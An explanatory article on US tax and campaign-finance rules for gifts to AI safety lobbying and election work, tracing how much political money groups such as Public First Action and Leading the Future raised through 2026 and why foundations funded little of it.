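# Why political money for AI safety is hard to raise, and whether donors should give it

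## Which kinds of giving can pay for lobbying and elections in the United States?

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Private donors pay for much of this work. In the United States, most of their money has gone to charities that do research or train researchers. Until 2026, very little went to people who lobby Congress for AI laws or try to elect politicians who would pass them. Tax and election law partly explain this, because the rules for gifts that fund research are quite different from the rules for gifts that fund lobbying or election campaigns.

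The donors belong to overlapping groups. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out where a gift does the most good, and many of its members have concluded that AI is among the gravest risks. Grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) give the largest sums. Employees of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, some of whom are rich from their shares, are a growing source of money.

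Suppose one such donor has $10,000 to give. The table follows the money to five destinations under the federal rules for 2025–26.

| Destination | Deductible? | What it can pay for | Donor's name public? | Cap on the gift | Who may give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Yes | Research, education, a little lobbying; no election campaigns | Generally no | None | Anyone |
| 501(c)(4) group | No | Unlimited lobbying, some electoral work | Generally no | None | Anyone, but foreign money may not go to elections |
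| Super PAC | No | Unlimited election spending, independent of candidates | Yes, above $200 a year | None | US citizens and permanent residents; also companies and unions |
| Candidate's campaign | No | The candidate's own campaign | Yes, above $200 per election cycle | $3,500 per election | US citizens and permanent residents |
| Donor-advised fund | Yes, on paying in | Later grants, in practice to charities | Generally no | None | Anyone |

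Political money means money that can legally pay for unlimited lobbying or for election campaigns, and that is not tax-deductible for the donor. In the table, gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, super PACs and candidates fit this definition.

### The charity and its lobbying allowance

A 501(c)(3) charity is named after a section of the tax code. *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions* (2025), from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, lists gifts to schools, hospitals and churches as deductible. It lists gifts to candidates, political groups and groups whose purpose is to lobby for changes in the law as not deductible. To use the deduction, a donor generally has to itemise, which means listing deductions one by one on the tax return instead of taking a standard amount. The total usually cannot exceed 60% of the donor's adjusted gross income.

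*Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, describes two ways of limiting how much a charity may lobby. By default, lobbying may form "no substantial part" of its activities, a limit with no set figure. A charity can instead choose a sliding scale, which lets it spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of annual expenditure, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. No more than $250,000 of that allowance may go toward urging the public to press legislators. A charity that overspends pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that regularly exceeds its allowance by more than half loses its tax exemption.

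On this scale, a charity reaches the $1 million ceiling once it spends $17 million a year. The donor's $10,000 raises a charity's lobbying allowance by $2,000 if the charity spends less than $500,000 a year, by $500 if it spends $5 million, and by nothing if it spends $30 million. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had elected to use the scale.

Asking a senator to vote for a bill counts as lobbying, but much policy work does not. An AI policy institute can generally publish a nonpartisan study of licensing rules for AI developers, testify when a congressional committee officially asks it to, and talk to the Commerce Department about a regulation without using up any of its lobbying allowance.

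A charity may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. If it does, it can lose its tax exemption and owe extra taxes, some of which its managers must pay personally.

### Why Congress subsidises charity but not politics

The Supreme Court set out the reasoning for limiting lobbying with deductible gifts in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). Taxation With Representation, a group that campaigned on federal tax policy, wanted to use such gifts for substantial lobbying. The IRS refused it charity status, and the group sued, partly on free speech grounds. The justices ruled against it unanimously. When a donor deducts a gift, the Treasury gives up the tax on that money, so the public in effect pays part of the gift. The Court held that Congress may decline to subsidise lobbying in this way, since the group remained free to lobby with money that nobody had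 deducted. The justices also found signs in the debates of 1934, when Congress first limited lobbying by charities, that legislators worried organisations would use deductible gifts to promote their members' private interests. The Court had already upheld a ban on deducting lobbying costs as business expenses in *Cammarano v. United States* (1959). Congress later allowed some of those deductions, but section 162(e) of the tax code now denies them to businesses for both lobbying and campaign spending. Congress does let veterans' organisations lobby without limit using deductible gifts, an exception that the Court in *Regan* accepted as rational. Congress left even less explanation for the ban on election work by charities. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, added it on the Senate floor in 1954 by analogy with the lobbying limit, which he misdescribed, and Chung reports no further discussion of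 it in the legislative history.

### The group that may lobby without limit

If the $10,000 goes to a 501(c)(4) group, a "social welfare" organisation under the tax code, all of it can pay for lobbying. The group may do nothing but lobby, provided the lobbying serves its social-welfare purpose. The group generally pays no income tax on its receipts, but the donor gets no charitable deduction. A business can sometimes deduct such a payment as an ordinary business expense, according to the IRS page *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*, but not the part spent on lobbying or campaigns.

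The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) group that urged Congress to pass laws against catastrophic AI risks, told donors that its status gave it "a bigger influence on policy" but meant their gifts were not tax-deductible. It laid off most of its staff in 2025 for lack of funds.

Such a group may also do electoral work, as long as this is not its primary activity. There is no exact threshold for "primary". The IRS considers everything a group does, including how it uses its money, buildings, and staff and volunteer time. In 2013 the agency proposed clearer rules, which drew a record number of public comments. It never finalized the rules, and Congress has since used spending bills to stop it from writing new ones. A group that spends on elections may owe a 21% tax on its election spending or its net investment income, whichever is smaller, so a group that is funded by gifts and has no investments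 owes almost nothing.

Donors to these groups mostly remain anonymous to the public. Since 2020 the IRS has not required 501(c)(4) groups to name their large donors on the annual return. The groups report the size of each large gift and keep the donors' names in case the agency asks. Election law can still require a group to disclose a donor publicly, for instance when someone gives specifically to pay for an election advertisement. Charities must name their large donors to the IRS, usually anyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year, but the agency removes those names before it releases a public charity's return.

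Many organisations run a charity and a 501(c)(4) group side by side. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, has a lobbying counterpart called the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Supreme Court pointed Taxation With Representation to this arrangement in 1983. As the justices understood the rules, the two bodies had to be separate corporations and keep records showing that no tax-deductible donations paid for lobbying. In a concurring opinion joined by two colleagues, Justice Harry Blackmun argued that the rules depended on this option, because a charity without a 501(c)(4) affiliate to speak through would lose its tax benefits for exercising a constitutional right.

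### Super PACs and campaigns

Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court allowed unlimited corporate and union spending on elections in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, a related case and later decisions by regulators created this new kind of committee, which could raise and spend unlimited sums. A super PAC can spend the donor's $10,000 on television advertisements, leaflets or door-knocking for or against a candidate, but it may not give any of the money to a candidate or a party, or coordinate its spending with them.

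Individuals, companies, unions and other political committees may give unlimited amounts to super PACs, according to *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the campaign-finance laws. Federal contractors, national banks and foreign nationals may not contribute. So an AI company with no federal contracts can give a super PAC any amount, and so can its founder.

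Hard money, meaning gifts made directly to a candidate's campaign, is tightly capped. In the cycle that ended with the election of 3 November 2026, an individual could give a candidate $3,500 per election, up from $3,300 in the previous cycle. The primary and the general election count separately, so an individual could give $7,000 in all (Inside Political Law, *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026*, 2025). The FEC adjusts the limit for inflation in odd-numbered years, so the next change is due in 2027.

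The donor can give only $7,000 of the $10,000 to one candidate. The remaining $3,000 could go to a second candidate or to an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which can itself give to candidates. Under the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), such a PAC may accept up to $5,000 a year from one person. The cap on gifts to candidates also means that a campaign cannot raise much hard money from a few rich supporters. To raise $700,000, it needs at least 100 donors. Hard money is valuable because the candidate's own staff decide how to spend it, while a super PAC has to choose its advertisements without consulting them.

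Donors to campaigns and super PACs cannot expect privacy. According to the FEC's *Sale or use of contributor information* (2018), a committee must report the name, address, occupation and employer of each person who gives more than $200 in an election cycle (for a campaign) or a calendar year (for a PAC). The FEC puts the reports online within 48 hours of receiving them, and anyone can then search them by a donor's name, employer or city. It is illegal to use the donor list to solicit money or for other commercial purposes, but a journalist may quote from it. When a 501(c)(4) group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the group in its report, but the people who funded the group might not appear.

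The only individuals who may give to campaigns, parties or super PACs are US citizens and permanent residents (green-card holders). A machine-learning researcher in California on a temporary work visa counts as a foreign national and cannot lawfully give a candidate any money. According to the FEC's *Foreign nationals* (2017), the researcher may volunteer unpaid but may not help a committee decide how to spend its election money.

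The ban on foreign nationals' election spending does not extend to lobbying. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), which the Supreme Court later affirmed, a federal court held that the ban covers money for candidates and parties, and spending that expressly advocates a candidate's election or defeat. It does not stop foreign nationals from spending money to argue about issues. The researcher on a visa can therefore pay for a 501(c)(4) group's campaign for an AI bill, as long as the group doesn't spend the money on elections.

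### The donor-advised fund

A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account for charitable giving, held by a sponsoring organisation that is itself a 501(c)(3) charity. A donor who puts in $10,000 takes the tax deduction for that year and can recommend grants later, possibly many years later. According to the IRS, the sponsoring organisation has legal control of the money as soon as it is given, and the donor can only advise on its use. The charity that receives a grant may not learn who recommended it.

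Because the sponsor is a charity, it is also barred from election work and cannot send the money to a candidate or a super PAC, even if the donor advises it to. In 2006, Congress also imposed a 20% tax on the sponsor for each "taxable distribution". *IRS Issues Proposed Regulations Governing Donor Advised Funds*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the term covers grants to individuals and grants for non-charitable purposes. Sponsors can make grants to 501(c)(4) groups in narrow circumstances, but in practice they give to charities.

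Paying into the account is also irreversible. A donor who puts $10,000 into a DAF in December and finds a promising candidate in March cannot take the money back, and can only support the candidate from other funds.

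## How little political money was there, and how much had it grown by late 2026?

Groups that want AI safety laws can raise money for different purposes. Lobbying money pays people to ask officials for particular laws. Public-education money pays for advertisements, polls and events about AI policy that don't tell anyone how to vote. Election money pays for campaigning for or against candidates. A single 501(c)(4) group can hold all three kinds, so the total it has raised doesn't show how much it can spend on each purpose.

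### Lobbying money from 2023 to 2025

The Center for AI Policy began filing lobbying reports in December 2023. It wanted Congress to make developers of powerful AI systems obtain licences and submit to independent audits. Its only lobbyists were three of its own staff. Their lobbying cost $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 in the second, according to Legis1, a website that reports on lobbying disclosures. Over its lifetime, the group disclosed roughly half a million dollars in lobbying spending.

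That figure understates the size of the organisation, which also published research and ran briefings for congressional staff. In two years its employees held 406 meetings with people who work in Congress. It closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough to continue. The group caused some of its own problems by hiring too quickly, putting people in jobs that did not suit them, and losing two founding members early on. These problems make its closure weaker evidence about how much a better-run group could have raised.

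Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a bipartisan advocacy group in Washington, almost certainly spent more on lobbying in 2025 than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. People who urged political giving in 2026 had cited the Action Fund's figure, only $310,000, as the 2025 lobbying spending of the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) group. Legis1 reported in 2026 that ARI had spent $2.81 million on lobbying since April 2024, or more than $1 million a year. Lobbying databases sometimes count payments to outside firms twice, because the client and the firm both report them. Even if half of ARI's total were double counting, the group would still have averaged over $500,000 a year.

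The other safety groups make less difference. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists $90,000 across three filings for Encode, a group that lobbies on AI safety and ethics. Those filings do not make up a calendar year. Legis1 reports that the AI Policy Network also lobbies in Washington, so the $310,000 does not represent the whole field.

A donor who cares only about catastrophic risk might not count all of ARI's lobbying, because ARI also lobbies on consumer protection. One of its bills was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted online without the subject's consent. Not counting ARI as a safety group could rescue the claim, but the claim should then be explicitly about groups that lobby mainly on catastrophic risk.

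Even with the corrected number, political spending is far below funding for research. In 2025 Coefficient Giving granted $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a charity that studies how to keep AI systems under control. It also gave nearly $40 million to MATS, a fellowship that trains safety researchers, and $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Together these grants came to about $102 million, roughly 36 times what ARI spent on lobbying in around two years. The comparison is rough because large grants can cover several years, and some gap is expected because a lobbying office costs much less than a research laboratory. Still, a very small fraction of that money would have kept the Center for AI Policy open.

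Companies were spending far more on lobbyists. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) put payments to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025. Lobbying firms earned $37.2 million from this work in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted $36 million of federal lobbying by eight large technology companies in the first half of 2025. That was about $320,000 for each day Congress was in session, slightly more than the Action Fund spent in the whole year.

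The two figures show how much company lobbying a congressional office heard for every visit from a safety group, but neither measures opposition to AI safety laws. Large technology companies lobby on taxes, privacy and much else, and the clients who pay for AI lobbying do not all want the same thing. Anthropic, for instance, lobbies on AI and favours some of the laws that safety groups want.

### Public-education money in 2026

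On 12 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a new 501(c)(4) group founded by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. The group wants AI companies to be more open about the risks of their models, supports export controls on AI chips, and opposes overriding state AI laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. The gift was about seven times what ARI had spent on lobbying over roughly the previous two years.

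Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its gift to influence federal elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed in April. (Transformer is a publication about AI politics, and Coefficient Giving is its main donor.) Anthropic's announcement had not mentioned any restriction, and many journalists had assumed that the money would pay for election advertisements. The company disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

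In July, Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action another $20 million, and this time it specified that the group may not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The $40 million is for public education and policy work. It still counts as political money, since policy work can presumably include lobbying.

In practice, education and campaigning are hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran an advertisement that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told people to call him and urge him to support AI safeguards. Transformer notes that the IRS does not necessarily treat this as political activity, because the advertisement never tells anyone how to vote.

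The gifts may also help with elections indirectly. Election work can't be a 501(c)(4) group's "primary activity," which most people take to mean that it must be less than half of the group's spending. So if Public First Action spends all of Anthropic's $40 million on education, it could in principle spend nearly $40 million on campaigns, though it would have to raise that money from other donors.

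In February, Carson told the New York Times that Public First Action had raised nearly $50 million. On 30 June the group said the total had passed $80 million, including $20 million from the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had made only its first gift by then, so if the group's figure is right, about $60 million came from other donors, most of whom it does not have to name. Anthropic's second gift would bring the total above $100 million.

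Company lobbying grew too. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $1 million by OpenAI and $7.1 million by Meta, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that it spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, on subjects that included export controls and AI safety standards. Anthropic therefore spent more on lobbying in half a year than ARI had in about two years. Some of this lobbying serves the same ends as the safety groups' work. But Anthropic has products to sell and decides what its lobbyists ask for, so a donor cannot treat them as a substitute for lobbyists without that commercial interest.

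### How much reached elections

Public First Action has three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and Public First PAC mostly collects money for the other two. The table gives their finances up to 30 September 2026. The figures come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), including its pages on Defending Our Values PAC and Public First PAC. The tracker compiles federal filings.

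| Super PAC | Raised | From Public First Action | From Public First PAC | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $20.74M | $15.40M | $4.05M | $0.67M |
| Defending Our Values | $8.41M | $7.94M | $0.30M | $0.63M |
| Public First | $4.91M | $1.00M | – | $0.48M |
| All three, without double counting | $29.71M | $24.34M | – | $1.78M |

The three PACs raised just under $30 million in total. Their separate totals add up to $34 million, but that counts twice the $4.35 million that Public First PAC passed to the other two. About four fifths of the money came through the 501(c)(4) group, and most of that arrived after the spring. In April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* could trace only $5.5 million from the group to its super PACs.

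Other trackers give lower figures. Molly White's *Public First* page on Citation Needed shows the three super PACs raising $12.9 million and spending $23.3 million. They can hardly have spent so much more than they raised, so the page probably misses some of the transfers.

The $24 million that Public First Action passed on is about 40% of the roughly $60 million it says it raised from donors other than Anthropic. The group may have spent the rest on lobbying and education or kept it for later. Other donors may also have attached conditions like Anthropic's. The super PACs' filings don't show which of these explanations is right, because they cover only money the super PACs received. The table's totals also stop at 30 September. Money that arrived in the last weeks of the campaign should appear in the super PACs' post-election reports, which were due on 3 December 2026.

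Employees of AI companies supplied most of the money that did not pass through Public First Action. Six people at Anthropic gave Public First PAC a total of $3.15 million, according to Citation Needed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million, and Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave $999,900. Kate Woolverton, an engineer at Google DeepMind, gave $250,000. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, counted at least $320,000 in gifts to federal races by DeepMind employees over two years, including Woolverton's.

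Some employees also gave hard money directly to candidates. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 such gifts, worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average was over $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. Half gave $6,500 or less in total, and the three largest together gave about $285,000, almost a third of the money. OpenAI employees made 162 gifts worth more than $300,000.

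Federal filings record a donor's employer but not the reason for the gift, so some of this money may not have been about AI. But the two candidates who received the most from Anthropic employees were both known for AI safety bills. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who wrote the state's RAISE Act, received $186,000. Each donor could give at most $7,000, so at least 27 people contributed to that total. Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's SB 53, received more than $110,000. The count stops in March, so the total for the year was probably higher.

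Anthropic also set up an ordinary PAC, AnthroPAC, in April, and planned for it to support candidates of both parties. Its money comes from voluntary employee contributions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Soon after its launch it had raised $119,019, which is too little to matter much compared with the super PACs' money.

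### Leading the Future

The main opponent of the Public First network is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state AI laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It has a super PAC for each party and a 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI.

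How far ahead Leading the Future was depends on which figures one compares.

| Measure | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by its own account | Over $80M (June 2026) | Over $140M (April 2026) |
| Raised by super PACs, in federal filings | $29.7M (September) | $75.8M (July) |
| Spent on House and Senate races by end of June | $20M | Over $24M |
| Super PACs' cash before the election | $1.8M (September) | $34M (October) |

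Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports Leading the Future's own total of $140 million, and Citation Needed gives the lower figure from federal filings. Some of the difference is probably money that donors had promised but not yet paid, and some may have gone to Build American AI, which does not report to the FEC as a super PAC does. Public First's $30 million also comes from filings, so it should be compared with the filings figure for Leading the Future, which is about two and a half times as large.

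Yet the two networks spent similar amounts in the first half of the year. The spending figures in the table come from CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). In late June, Fortune (2026) cited a Transformer tally in which safety groups had spent more than the other side, nearly $28 million against $22 million. That tally probably included super PACs outside the Public First network. By either count, safety donors had gone in a few months from having almost no election money to roughly matching their main opponent in the primaries, although more than half of the Public First network's spending went to one race, which Bores lost.

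Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Leading the Future's main super PAC held $31.5 million at the end of June, even after sending $20 million to its affiliates. The three Public First super PACs held about $2.1 million between them, and Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that tech workers support, had nearly $400,000. Public First Action could send its super PACs more money at any time, so their low balances do not mean that the whole network was nearly out of money. But Leading the Future could plan for the autumn with cash already in its election accounts. The October figure in the table comes from Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the news site The Intercept.

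AI super PACs of every kind spent $79 million on House and Senate races during the election cycle, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million still in the bank, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future can carry that money into the next elections.

Others on Leading the Future's side also had money. Meta planned to spend $65 million on super PACs to elect state officials friendly to AI. A 501(c)(4) group led by Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to Donald Trump, said it would spend $100 million, though tax law would keep most of that out of election campaigns.

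Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. That total includes Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, which are among the largest on the safety side, so citing all of it as money spent against AI safety would be wrong.

### Where money was still short

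The AI safety movement once had hardly any political money, but that had changed by late 2026. Public First Action's own estimate of its funds at the end of June was more than 250 times the Action Fund's 2025 lobbying budget. Money for public education had grown the most, and Anthropic alone had committed $40 million to education and policy work.

The new money did not automatically reach older or smaller organisations. Public First Action can run national advertisements while a group with three lobbyists struggles to pay them. Whether the Action Fund, Encode or the AI Policy Network needs more money therefore depends on its own budget and what it would do with another gift.

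Money that could be spent directly on elections remained harder to find. By the end of September, the Public First super PACs had spent most of what they had raised, and the largest gifts to their parent group could not be used for elections. Hard money was even scarcer, because each gift is capped, so a few very rich supporters cannot make up for a shortage of donors.

People had reason to claim in 2025 that political work was badly underfunded. The Center for AI Policy had closed, while three research and training charities had received about $102 million from a single funder. But Public First Action has raised most of its money since those claims were made. A donor who still relies on them in late 2026 could give to the wrong organisation, because another $10,000 may matter a great deal to a small lobbying group or a candidate but very little to a network that says it has raised over $80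 million.

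## Why did foundations and donor-advised funds leave the gap unfilled?

Foundations and donor-advised funds had many times the money needed to keep a group like the Center for AI Policy open. Tax law stopped them from funding election campaigns and made funding lobbying awkward, but they funded less than the law allowed. Some avoided politically contentious groups, and some wrote grant contracts that were stricter than the tax code.

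### What a private foundation may pay for

A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity that usually gets its money from one family or company and gives it to other organisations. One example is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which is Coefficient Giving's main funder. Section 4945 of the tax code taxes private foundations on anything they spend to influence legislation or the outcome of a particular election. They cannot use the sliding scale that gives other charities a lobbying allowance.

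A foundation that gives a group $100,000 to lobby for an AI licensing bill owes a 20% tax, or $20,000. A manager who approved the grant knowing that it broke the rule personally owes another 5%, or $5,000. If the foundation doesn't correct the violation, which generally means trying to get the money back, it owes a further $100,000, and a manager who refuses to agree to the correction can owe $20,000 more. A foundation that spends money on elections owes the same taxes and can also lose its tax exemption.

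A foundation can still give to a 501(c)(4) group if it exercises "expenditure responsibility". The foundation first looks into the group's management and record. The group then signs an agreement to spend the money only on the stated purpose, return any money it spends on something else, keep records and report back every year. The foundation reports the grant to the IRS, and if the group misuses the money, the foundation must try to recover it and withhold further payments. Because the group is not a charity, the group must also keep the grant in a separate fund for charitable purposes.

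The agreement must forbid the group from spending the grant on lobbying or elections, so the foundation does all this paperwork to fund research or education that a charity could have done. However, the grant does let the group move other donors' money from research to lobbying.

Foundations can more easily support charities that lobby. Under Treasury regulations, a foundation owes no tax when it gives general support to a public charity that does some lobbying, provided it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. It can also fund a project that includes lobbying, up to the cost of the project's other parts. If a campaign for AI audits costs $500,000, including $100,000 for lobbying, the foundation can give up to $400,000 and the charity must raise the rest elsewhere.

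This route could have paid for a useful amount of lobbying. Under the sliding scale, a charity that spends $5 million a year may spend $400,000 of it on lobbying, which is more than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent in 2025. Foundations could have supplied much of that charity's budget. The law therefore fully explains why foundations gave nothing to election campaigns, but only partly why lobbyists were so short of money.

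### Donor-advised funds and employer matching

The sponsor of a donor-advised fund (DAF) faces similar rules. It can send money to an ordinary public charity without any special investigation. If a donor recommends a 501(c)(4) group, the sponsor has to exercise expenditure responsibility and make sure the money serves a charitable purpose. Otherwise it owes the 20% tax on the grant, and a manager who knowingly approved the grant can owe a 5% tax. Large sponsors process grants for thousands of donors and charge each a small fee, so they have little reason to investigate one lobbying group for one donor when it is simpler to accept only charities.

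A donor with a DAF can still support some lobbying by recommending a grant to an advocacy charity, which may then lobby up to its own legal limit.

Employers who match their workers' donations also usually match only gifts to charities. If the company pays through its own foundation, the rules for foundations apply. If it pays directly, it can generally deduct a charitable gift but not a payment for lobbying or campaigns. A company may also be unwilling to fund its employees' politics, particularly when they disagree with each other. But no general rule stops an employer from matching a gift to a 501(c)(4) group that lobbies, so the usual restriction is partly a business decision.

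### What Coefficient Giving chose to fund

Coefficient Giving has more freedom than Good Ventures because it also works with other donors, and it can direct money to 501(c)(4) groups. In August 2024, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it made a $3 million general-support grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which later outspent the Action Fund on lobbying. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee, 2025) quotes Tristan Williams, who had written about the closure of the Center for AI Policy. Williams found that Open Philanthropy had made large grants for both ARI's 501(c)(4) work and its charitable work, so ARI was less short of money than similar groups.

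The largest funder in AI safety was therefore able to fund a lobbying group when it approved of one. ARI is bipartisan and works on consumer protection as well as catastrophic risk, so it was probably an easier choice than a group that campaigns against AI companies. Coefficient has openly said it is badly placed to fund politically charged advocacy.

Coefficient was willing to fund AI policy work. In 2025 it made grants of more than $1 million each to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute; the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank; and Global Shield, which advocates policies to prevent global catastrophes. So its caution seems to have been about political controversy rather than policy or advocacy in general.

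Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, wrote in January 2025 that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation. Tax law cannot explain this decision, because American think tanks are mostly charities, which a private foundation can support without the special procedures for 501(c)(4) groups. The decision came at a bad time for influencing AI legislation, because Republicans were about to control the presidency and both houses of Congress.

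A funder may have good reasons to be this cautious. Coefficient also supports work on global health and animal welfare, and those grantees could suffer if one party came to see their funder as an opponent. The researchers and think tanks it funds may also find it easier to get meetings with officials if their main donor does not pay for attacks on those officials. Some political projects are still worth funding, but supporting them is riskier for a funder with hundreds of other grantees than for an individual donor.

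Coefficient's decisions had a large effect because AI safety had so few other big funders. Todd estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety, and that many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. In October 2025, Coefficient acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged new donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Coefficient has also estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. The estimate covers more than political work, but it implies that Coefficient knew its limits were leaving good projects unfunded.

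A shortage of staff may explain some of what looks like disapproval. By late 2025, Coefficient's technical safety team had only three grant investigators, who evaluated more than $140 million of grants that year, or about $47 million each. For anyone with that workload, reviewing a lobbying group's $300,000 request, with its extra legal questions, would have been an inefficient use of time. But this team funds technical research, so its workload is only indirect evidence of how Coefficient treated political groups.

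Other advisers to donors had their own reasons to avoid controversy. Longview Philanthropy, which helps wealthy people give to AI safety, runs a fund for projects with "legible" plans that will appeal to many different donors. A protest group or a campaign against a particular company would have trouble meeting that standard.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) were more willing to support open campaigning. The fund's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype. FLI, which campaigns on AI risks, received $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. According to the assessment that Eevee quotes, both gave to Encode, and FLI's grant was larger. FLI also has its own 501(c)(4) group, which Williams thought was already so well funded that another gift might achieve little.

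These funders worked under the same tax code as Coefficient, so their grants are evidence that judgement mattered. But they could not have filled the gap in election money, because the law bars charities and foreign nationals such as Tallinn from paying for campaigns.

### Grant contracts that were stricter than the law

Many grantmakers in effective altruism are public charities, which can legally spend some of their money on lobbying, but several limited their grants to purposes a 501(c)(3) charity could pursue.

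In 2023, Manifund, a charity that lets donors fund projects by individuals and small organisations, agreed to support an independent campaigner who wanted to pause AI development. Its standard contract required the recipient to carry out only 501(c)(3) activities, but the law allowed Manifund to fund advocacy that included lobbying, as long as lobbying was not a substantial part of everything it funded. Manifund eventually wrote a new contract on those terms.

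A charity might start with the stricter contract because, if no grantee lobbies, it does not have to track how much of its allowance grantees have used. Small grantmakers also have few people to negotiate exceptions. Even EA Funds, a larger grantmaker in the same movement, spent only about $700,000 on overhead in a year when it distributed more than $30 million.

This caution probably cost the movement less money than the law or the big funders' preferences did. A public charity can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, and grants it earmarks for lobbying count toward that limit. Manifund also changed its contract when a recipient needed different terms. If a campaigner reads the standard terms and never applies, the loss is harder to see.

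### Did tax status matter more than dislike of advocacy?

In 2026 some people urged individual donors to switch from charities to 501(c)(4) groups, partly because foundations could not easily pay for lobbying. Michael Dickens, who writes about his own donations to reduce AI risk, agreed that the field needed more advocacy but doubted that tax status was the main problem. Dickens pointed out that some advocacy groups are charities:

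- PauseAI US organises protests for a halt to AI development.
- Palisade Research demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour to the public and policymakers.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues against building superhuman AI.

Foundations and DAFs can give to all three groups without any special procedure. Yet Dickens said the groups were short of money too, except perhaps MIRI. Dickens thought this was because most big funders dislike advocacy about extinction risk, with a few exceptions such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If tax status were the main obstacle, these charities should have found money much more easily than 501(c)(4) groups did.

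The reply was that a charity can at least ask foundations, DAF holders and matching schemes for money, while a lobbying group mostly cannot, so an individual who can give to either should give to the lobbying group because fewer others can. Eevee had made the same point in October 2025, arguing that an individual's gift to a 501(c)(4) group is worth more, all else being equal, because foundations can fill a charity's funding gap more easily.

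This reply is compatible with Dickens's explanation of why advocacy groups had so little money, because it concerns where an individual's next gift will help most. It also assumes that foundations are willing to fill the charity's funding gap. If every foundation dislikes PauseAI US, the group's access to foundations helps it very little, and a donor who likes its work has no reason to expect someone else to fund it.

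Dickens's evidence is a short list of groups and an impression of their finances. A better test is to compare groups with the same tax status, and funders treated these very differently. ARI and the Center for AI Policy were both 501(c)(4) groups that lobbied Congress, but ARI received millions while the Center for AI Policy closed. The Center for AI Policy had management problems, which may partly explain the difference. Among charities, Good Ventures stopped funding conservative think tanks while Coefficient was giving tens of millions of dollars to research and training.

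Similarly, Public First Action raised more than $80 million in 2026, by its own account, although its donors could not deduct their gifts. Its tax status did not stop it from growing quickly once rich donors and a company wanted to pay for this kind of work.

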